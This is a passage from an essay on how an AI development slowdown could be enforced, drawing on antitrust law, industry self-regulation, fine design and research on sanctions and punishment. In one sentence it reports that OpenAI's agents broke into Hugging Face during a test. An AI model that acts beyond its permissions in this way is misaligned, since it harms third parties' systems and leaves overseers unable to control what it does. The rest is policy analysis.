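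The Paris Call followed on 9 November. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it was signed by six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Google and Meta did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers "se comprometen" (commit) to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their models and set up ways to interrupt them. The signers only "estudiarán" (will study) whether to create a mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué specifies neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime.

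### When joint punishment is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead warns that courts could treat a joint pause by AI developers as one of these. Even if courts did weigh the benefits and harms of a pause, they might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

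A promise to cut off a defector adds the risk of an illegal boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their work. The guild sent people to inspect the shops, held hearings on whether a dress was a copy, and fined members that supplied a banned shop. This was much like a treaty with promised sanctions, with inspectors, a body to find breaches, and a penalty that every member had to apply. The Court did not accept the wrong done by copying as an excuse for the boycott.

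A pact that required Google, Microsoft and Nvidia to stop supplying a developer that exceeded a compute threshold would look very similar. Courts have become more tolerant of some boycotts since 1941, but they are still likely to condemn a boycott by a group that controls something its target needs to compete, such as advanced chips.

A company acting alone has much more freedom. American law generally lets sellers choose their customers, so Google could decide by itself to stop renting chips to a reckless developer, subject to its contracts and the rules on monopolies. Felstead finds a similar pattern in proposals for a pause, where the legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to stop and high if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor carry a risk between the two, but they could still work like an agreement among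 rivals, because one developer's failed test would stop another's work.

Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, verification and consequences for defection) also help prove that an agreement exists. A precise promise makes states' threats more believable. When companies make one, it also gives anyone who sues them better evidence.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the waiver

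Four consumers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and Altman's as proof of intent.

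The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, since executives can publicly praise the same idea without making a deal. A signed pact with penalties would remove most of that doubt.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep smaller rivals out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

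In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without either.

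Miller, a practising lawyer, thinks companies are already freer to work together on safety than the debate suggests. That is probably true of shared tests and incident reports, but less so of joint penalties. A letter from the Justice Department would also not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

### What each company stands to lose

An exemption would allow companies to punish a defector, but they would also have to be willing to do so. The table compares four positions in the industry.

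| Position | What a slowdown would cost | Power over a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Sales of its next model, while its data-centre bills continue | Little, apart from speeding up again |
| Developer that is behind | Little, if the limit is well above its current models | Little, but it may win the defector's customers |
| Chip maker that sells to everyone, such as Nvidia | Orders from the whole industry | Can stop deliveries |
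| Developer that rents computing from a rival, as Anthropic does from Google | Depends on how close it is to the limit | Almost none over the rival that supplies it |

Waiting is expensive for a leading developer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, and it has committed large sums to infrastructure. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown. A fixed ceiling on compute stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress protects its lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would mainly benefit large, established companies such as Anthropic.

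Companies also differ from states in what they gain by punishing. The Netherlands would lose exports by joining a chip ban, but OpenAI would probably gain customers if other companies forced xAI to stop training for a year. Developers therefore have less reason to leave punishment to others and more reason to exaggerate a rival's breach. This is one reason competition law limits their power to judge each other. Suppliers have the opposite incentive because they lose sales by cutting off a customer, although Nvidia would lose little while chips were scarce, since it could sell them to another buyer.

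Shared ownership complicates these incentives. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also owns part of it, so cutting Anthropic off would help Google's own models but reduce its rental income and the value of its stake. *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27%, which would give Microsoft a conflict of interest in any group that had to punish OpenAI.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

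American nuclear operators built a stronger system of self-regulation after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and rates each plant about every two years. The ratings are confidential, but the operators' chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how they compare, so the head of a badly run plant faces embarrassment in front of peers. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant.

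INPO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, but other organizations can. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, requires operators to carry property insurance. An operator that INPO expelled could therefore lose its insurance and eventually its licence, even if the other operators had not agreed to boycott it.

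Peer pressure needed the Commission's support. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe criticism of its management, and the chairman and president left within months.

The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the Commission also tightened its rules during that time and operators improved their equipment. Neither INPO nor the Commission noticed that acid was eating through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until workers discovered it in 2002.

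The chemical industry started with a weaker design. Canadian producers created Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. The main American trade association made participation a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but they assessed their own progress, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

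*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that American plants reported to the government, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies with poor records were more likely to join, so the programme may not have caused the difference, but the results provide no evidence that it helped. The association later required outside certification.

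Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found a better result for accidents, estimating that membership cut them by about two-thirds. An accident damages a company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers likewise have their own reasons to stop their agents from breaking into company computers, so pledges without penalties may be enough to spread good practice there. Such pledges are less likely to work for a compute limit, because a developer that exceeds it keeps the profit while everyone shares the danger.

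The White House accord asks for an outside auditor from the start, which early Responsible Care did not, but the audit lacks the kind of backing that INPO has. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf objects that these supervisors have an effect only because governments can impose serious penalties. Evaluators may also depend on the companies they check. Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders.

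AI developers are also harder to organise than nuclear operators were in 1979. Most nuclear operators had a local monopoly, so they could share their mistakes fairly safely, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers.

### Setting a fine that companies will accept

When membership is voluntary, a regulator that raises fines discourages cheating but also discourages honest developers from joining, because inspectors sometimes accuse the wrong company. A simple model shows how wide a range of fines would deter cheating without keeping honest developers out.

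Suppose that membership is worth *V* to a developer and that following the rules costs *C*. A member that cheats avoids this cost, gains an extra *G* and spends *H* on hiding the breach. The regulator fines a cheat with probability *p* and an honest member with probability *h*, and the fine is *F*. On average, an honest member gets *V* − *C* − *hF*, a cheat gets *V* + *G* − *H* − *pF*, and an outsider gets nothing. Honest membership is the best choice only if

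(*G* + *C* − *H*) ÷ (*p* − *h*) < *F* < (*V* − *C*) ÷ *h*.

In an invented example, *V* = 0.48, *C* = 0.20, *G* = 0.35 and *H* = 0.10, in billions of euros, with *p* = 0.50 and *h* = 0.06. The fine must then be more than 0.45 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 1.02 and less than 0.28 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 4.67. Doubling it from 2 to 4 would stay within these limits but would reduce an honest member's gain from 0.16 to 0.04.

Better detection avoids that drawback. If the regulator caught 75% of cheats instead of 50%, the smallest effective fine would fall to about 0.65, and honest members would be no worse off. This assumes that closer inspection causes no extra false accusations and reveals no trade secrets, which is optimistic when inspectors are examining a company's most valuable model.

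Whether a fine can work also depends on participation. The example assumes that the agreement covers 60% of frontier computing capacity and that the value of membership rises in proportion to coverage. At 30% coverage, *V* falls to 0.24 and the largest acceptable fine to about 0.67, which is less than the 1.02 needed to prevent cheating, so no fine would work. The model also assumes, optimistically, that outsiders gain nothing. If a developer could make 0.28 or more by racing ahead while members held back, it would stay out even with no fine.

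### Leaving the penalty to the state

A law can solve both the boycott problem and the participation problem. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at stated capability thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. The same applies to suppliers. If the law required Nvidia and every cloud company to stop serving a developer after a published finding of breach, none of them would need an agreement with its rivals or worry that a competitor would take the order. Developers also could not escape the fine by declining to join, as they can in the model. Amodei considers regulation the most effective method because it covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

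American officials have already shown how quickly a state can act. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model, after researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the government for acting in private on unpublished criteria. The Pentagon was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which makes it harder for outsiders to rule out a political motive.

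Rules agreed in advance would reduce that risk. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model's release after an outside assessment, but only for four listed dangers and with protection against political favouritism. A compute agreement would also have to cover training, because a developer can lose control of a model it has never released. This happened to OpenAI in July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

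It makes sense for states to impose the heavy penalties and for companies to supply the measurements, but governments have reasons to spare their own developers. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump answered the September calls by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause before a model became dangerous, so that neither has to hold back alone. Each government would then have to punish its own companies, and the other would need a way to respond if it refused.

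Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call would let European governments penalise foreign developers directly. An American company with many European customers would have a lot to lose, but a company that used its most dangerous model only internally could break the rules without losing any sales of that model.

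## What statistical studies and experiments show

The League's embargo on Italy and the EU's sanctions on Russia are well known partly because they were difficult, so they may make joint punishment look worse than it usually is. Older research had this problem too. According to Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, scholars long concluded from prominent cases that sanctions don't work, but those cases were prominent because they had dragged on without success. Studies with larger samples avoid some of this bias, but they compare lone states with coalitions, or coalitions backed by an institution with coalitions that weren't. None directly compares promised sanctions with optional ones.

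### Coalitions with and without an institution

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin studied why countries join sanctions that another state is organising. She used 99 cases since 1945 and four detailed histories, including Britain's sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War. Other states were more likely to join when the leading state bore heavy costs and worked through an international institution, since both made it embarrassing for the leader to back down.

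The estimates behind this finding are imprecise. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, admits that in every situation the article considers, the predicted number of cooperating countries could be as low as one. The sample also leaves out sanctions that never happened because no state was willing to lead.

Sanctions may fail even when a coalition forms. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, examined 110 sanctions cases from between 1914 and 1990 and measured how far the target gave in. Other countries did not cooperate at all in more than half of the cases, and cooperated a lot in only ten. Sanctions were less likely to succeed when countries cooperated without the support of an international organisation than when one country acted alone.

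Drezner tested several explanations. Coalitions did not form mainly in territorial disputes or against old enemies, where targets would have been stubborn anyway. Average damage to the target rose from about 1% of its national income when one country acted alone to 3.6% when cooperation was greatest, so smuggling was not the main problem either. The remaining explanation is that targets expect a loose coalition to break up, so they wait for that to happen.

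Eight days after President Carter announced an American grain embargo on the Soviet Union in 1980, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their own sales. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25% above the market price. Argentina dropped out of the embargo, Australia and Canada began to sell more, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons of grain that year.

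Drezner's published estimates also show how much an institution might help. The table scores each kind of sanction on the model's own scale, relative to one country acting alone. A higher score means the target is more likely to give in. The last column adds the effect of the greater damage that coalitions do on average.

| Who imposes the sanctions | Score at equal damage | Score with the extra damage |
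|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 0 | 0 |
| Broad coalition without an institution | −1.67 | −1.26 |
| Broad coalition with an institution | +0.17 | +0.66 |

The gap between the two kinds of coalition is large. The advantage of an institutional coalition over a single country is much smaller and could easily be due to chance, because only 24 episodes had institutional support.

Drezner counts an institution as involved whether it ordered the sanctions or merely approved of them, so a binding Security Council order and a sympathetic resolution get the same code. This is a more serious weakness for comparing promised and optional sanctions. Drezner thinks institutions help mainly by reassuring members that the others will stay, and doubts that they help by punishing those that leave. If he is right, regular meetings and shared information might provide much of the benefit of a binding promise.

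### Why newer data changed the verdict

*Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan, 2002) attributes the poor record of coalitions to their members' different aims. If one member cares about nuclear weapons and another about human rights, a target can offer each something the other dislikes. A coalition with a single demand is harder to divide, which favours a compute agreement that demands only an end to a forbidden training run.

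*Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) repeated the comparison with a new dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), and found that coalitions succeeded more often than single countries. The number of issues and the involvement of an institution still mattered, as the earlier argument predicted. *Reputation or interaction* (Walentek, 2022) used a later version of the data, in which 56% of 285 multilateral cases succeeded, compared with 35% of 1,040 unilateral ones.

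Drezner's data cover only sanctions that governments imposed, whereas TIES also includes threats. Nearly half of the 1,412 cases in the 2014 version of TIES are purely trade disputes, and researchers using the dataset often count a negotiated settlement as a success. A settlement in a trade dispute, such as a compromise over lumber tariffs, is a poor guide to whether a nuclear power would abandon a valuable AI project.

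The gap of 21 percentage points is also a raw comparison, and coalitions may have chosen easier disputes or had an institution's support more often. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested eighteen possible causes of success in every combination, running 262,143 regressions to see which factors mattered regardless of the choice of model. Heavy costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were consistently associated with success, for both threats and imposed sanctions. Having more than one country impose the sanctions had no consistent effect. These findings are closer to Drezner's result than the raw success rates are, although the regressions did not test whether a coalition works differently when an institution supports it.

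A leading state's reputation may affect whether others join its coalition. Walentek finds that leading states whose recent threats had shown strong commitment were more likely to attract partners. Those with a weak record were more likely to attract partners if they had spent many years in international organisations. The study measures only the leader's commitment, so it cannot show whether the partners stayed.

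### Threats that leave no sanction to count

When a threat succeeds, the target changes course and no one has to impose a sanction. A study of imposed sanctions therefore misses these successes and keeps the targets most determined to resist. The invented figures below show how this can make a strong coalition look worse than a weak one.

| | Weak coalition | Strong coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 100 | 100 |
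| Targets that give in to the threat | 20 | 60 |
| Sanctions imposed | 80 | 40 |
| Targets that give in to the sanctions | 20 | 8 |
| Success rate of imposed sanctions | 25% | 20% |
| Success rate of all threats | 40% | 68% |

This problem is one reason researchers built TIES, in which 40% of the cases never got beyond a threat. But even TIES would miss a promised sanction that worked perfectly. Morgan and colleagues start a case when a government makes an explicit threat or when a country violates an existing sanctions law. They leave out standing threats that nobody tests, because counting them would mean recording a US threat against almost every country in the world. TIES would therefore include a single breach of a compute agreement but not twenty years in which the agreement deterred all its members.

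Selection also affects which coalitions get institutional support. *Sanctions-Busting, Material Power, and Institutional Support for Economic Sanctions* (2023), a study of 1,038 episodes, finds that governments seek this support when they expect other countries to undermine the sanctions. Supported sanctions would then be the harder cases, and simply comparing them with unsupported ones would understate how much institutions help. But the study also argues that powerful states are better able to get support, which would bias the comparison the other way.

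### Which institutions prevent evasion

Early and Spice (2015) studied whether countries increased their trade with sanctioned states in 164 episodes between 1950 and 2002. Early's essay *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014) summarises the results. Sanctions by the European Union and the Arab League kept their own members from increasing such trade on a large scale, but sanctions by the United Nations and the larger American and African organisations did not. Early argues that small organisations do better because they can watch their members more closely, compensate them more easily and agree more readily on whom to punish.

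The sample included only two small organisations, so it's hard to be sure that size was the reason. The European Union also had a court, a common market and fairly similar governments. Still, the finding gives some support for choosing a small agreement among chip suppliers over a worldwide one. It is less encouraging for the proposed coalition of thirty middle powers, which would be about twice the size of the EU in 2002.

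*Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (Early 2009) finds in 77 cases from 1950 to 1990 that close allies of the country imposing sanctions were more likely than other states to take over its trade with the target. Many of those allies had never promised to join the sanctions. Their behaviour shows that a government can't rely much on goodwill when its partners could profit.

Cho (2024), in *Three Essays on Economic Sanctions*, argues that a state whose exports compete with the target's may join sanctions to win the target's customers. The effect of joint action on coalition members' own losses varies with the goods sanctioned. In simulations summarised by the journal Economic Policy, acting together reduced these losses for sanctions on Russia but increased them for a full oil and gas embargo on Iran. If China had joined, Iran's losses would have risen by nearly 75% and Russia's by about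 22%. These figures measure economic harm, which a determined government may accept without changing its policy.

### How often allies keep their promises

Military alliances provide the best long record of promises to act together. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) compared what allies did in wars between 1816 and 1944 with what their treaties required. Allies kept their promises about 75% of the time. An earlier count put the figure at 27% because it treated allies that stayed out of a war as unreliable even if their treaty did not require them to fight.

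*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003, used newer data on treaties and wars, and found that states kept only 50% of their commitments. The extra years explain most of the drop from the earlier estimate, since the rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. States kept 41% of their promises to defend an ally and 78% of their promises to stay neutral, which were usually easier to keep.

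In the earlier numerical example, the defector had to believe that the members would keep their promise with a probability of at least 0.91. At 0.75 its expected loss is

(108 × 0.75) + (18 × 0.25) = 85.5,

which is below the 100 it gains from the breach. At 0.5 the expected loss is 63. If members of a compute agreement were only as reliable as military allies, their promise would not deter this defector.

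But these rates probably make alliances look less reliable than they are. Attackers prefer victims whose allies seem likely to stay out, so the promises tested in war are often the doubtful ones. NATO's members fought no war in this period to defend one another's territory in Europe against an invading state, so the alliance's most important promise could not raise the rate after 1945. *Defense Pacts* (Johnson and Leeds, 2011) found that between 1816 and 2001, states with allies bound to defend them were less likely to be targeted in the first place. Alliance promises can therefore deter attacks even though governments break many of them when war comes.

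A chip embargo is much less dangerous than a war, which should make it easier to carry out. It is also easier to abandon quietly, because a government can approve a few export licences at a time, whereas a failure to send troops is obvious to everyone.

### Who pays to punish in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who faces which rules. Many use a public goods game, in which each player earns the most by keeping their money, though the group earns the most if everyone shares. In Fehr and Gächter (2002), *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, students in groups of four received 20 money units each. Each unit a player put into a common project paid 0.4 to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. After seeing the contributions, players could spend one unit to take three away from another player.

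The groups changed after every round, so players who punished a free-rider never met that person again. Even so, 84% of the 240 students punished someone at least once. By the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of the students gave at least 15 units, while without punishment about three-quarters gave 5 or less. This is good evidence for optional punishment, and it contradicts the simple prediction that nobody will pay to punish when others can do it.

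Fehr and Gächter's result depends on free-riders being unable to retaliate. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let punished players retaliate. They did so after about a quarter of all punishments, others became less willing to punish, and cooperation collapsed. These groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish. The situation of South Korea and the Netherlands is much closer to this experiment than to Fehr and Gächter's.

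Members can also pay for a shared punishment system in advance. In *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (Yamagishi 1986), Japanese participants could contribute to a fund for fining the least cooperative member of their group. Those who distrusted others contributed little to the common project without the fund, but they were willing to pay into the fund and cooperated more once it was strong. Distrust between Washington and Beijing might therefore give both governments a reason to want binding penalties, if they could agree on who would control the penalties.

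Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An Economic Experiment Reveals That Humans Prefer Pool Punishment*, let players choose between punishing individually and paying into a common system, which cost money even when there was nobody to punish. Most players still chose the common system if it also punished those who cooperated but did not pay for enforcement. Punishing those players is the laboratory equivalent of a penalty for staying out of sanctions.

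Players may need time to see the advantage of sanctions. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), only about a third of the participants first chose a group with punishment over one without it. After thirty rounds more than 90% had chosen it, but governments negotiating over dangerous AI may not get thirty attempts.

Players also care about who else is bound. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let members of a group decide whether to join an organisation that would fine any member who contributed less than the full amount. Those who joined then had to approve the organisation unanimously, and those outside could free-ride without being fined. Theory predicted that some groups would accept a smaller organisation because its members would still gain, but players often rejected one that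 left anybody out. Under the middle-powers proposal, governments would have to accept a similar arrangement, since it would begin while the most important AI developers were still outside.

### Punishing only if enough others do

A member can avoid punishing alone by making its promise to punish conditional on others' willingness. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, modelled this idea mathematically. Members first signal that they are willing to punish, which uses some resources, and they punish only if enough others have signalled too. If too few have, each willing member loses only the small amount it spent on signalling. Punishers can then survive even when uncommon, which is difficult if each has to act alone.

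Their model assumes that punishment becomes cheaper as more members take part. Suppose that member A in the earlier example would lose 15 by imposing sanctions alone, made up of 5 in lost sales and 10 in retaliation. If all five members joined and the defector divided the same retaliation equally among them, A would lose

5 + (10 ÷ 5) = 7,

which is less than the 8 it gains from taking part. A would therefore join if it were sure that the others would. But if lost sales made up 10 of the 15, A would still lose 11, and a conditional promise would not bring it in. Other suppliers can share the risk of Chinese retaliation against the Netherlands, but their participation does not replace ASML's revenue.

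A compute agreement could apply this condition by starting its embargo only once suppliers of, say, 90% of advanced memory chips had confirmed that they would stop sales. No supplier would then have to worry about losing orders to a large competitor. But a supplier with more than a tenth of the market could prevent the embargo by staying silent, and the defector would know which suppliers to approach.

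### When players are unequal

Inequality between players can make punishment easier to organise. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Costly Punishment*, ran an experiment in which only one player needed to punish. When punishing cost one player less than the rest, groups tacitly left it to that player. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, gave some players more effective punishments than others. These groups cooperated about as well as groups of equals, and the stronger players punished more.

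Neither experiment matches the problem with chips, where the member that can do the most harm often has the most to lose. *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2009) reports a less hopeful result. In each privileged group, one player gained enough from the common project to make paying for it alone worthwhile. Punishment raised contributions less in these groups than in ordinary ones, partly because players aimed it less consistently at the worst free-riders. A coalition in which the United States wants enforcement far more than anyone else could have the same weakness.

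Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, tested whether cooperation on trade could support cooperation on a shared problem. If players withhold trade from those who do not contribute, someone who expects the rest to contribute does better by contributing too. Their results suggest that this link can help, but it works best when the punishers lose little by withholding trade. Nordhaus's climate club also requires this condition.

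### From students to governments

The most obvious objection to these experiments, though perhaps not the most serious, is that the stakes are small. Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2008), in *Does Stake Size Matter for Cooperation and Punishment?*, raised the stakes and found no significant change in cooperation or punishment. Even their larger sums were trivial compared with the value of a national industry.

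A bigger difference is that the researcher enforces the rules. When players choose a system of fines, a computer deducts the money, and no player can refuse to pay or appeal to voters at home. The experiments therefore show that people will often choose binding rules, but they provide little evidence about whether a government would keep following them. The record of alliances is better evidence on that question, and it is mixed.

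Experiments and statistical studies also give different results on voluntary punishment. Most students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished strangers at their own expense, while more than half of the sanctions in Drezner's sample attracted no help from other countries. Fear of retaliation could explain much of the difference, as could lobbying by companies that want to keep trading. Anger may also play a part, since a student can act on it within seconds, while an embargo has to go through ministries and parliaments.

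Experienced officials may reject a deal that would leave them better off. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) asked 102 policy and business leaders to play a game in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The leaders were more likely than students to reject low offers. A Dutch minister might likewise reject an agreement that would make the Netherlands safer if ASML had to bear most of the cost and the other members offered nothing in return.
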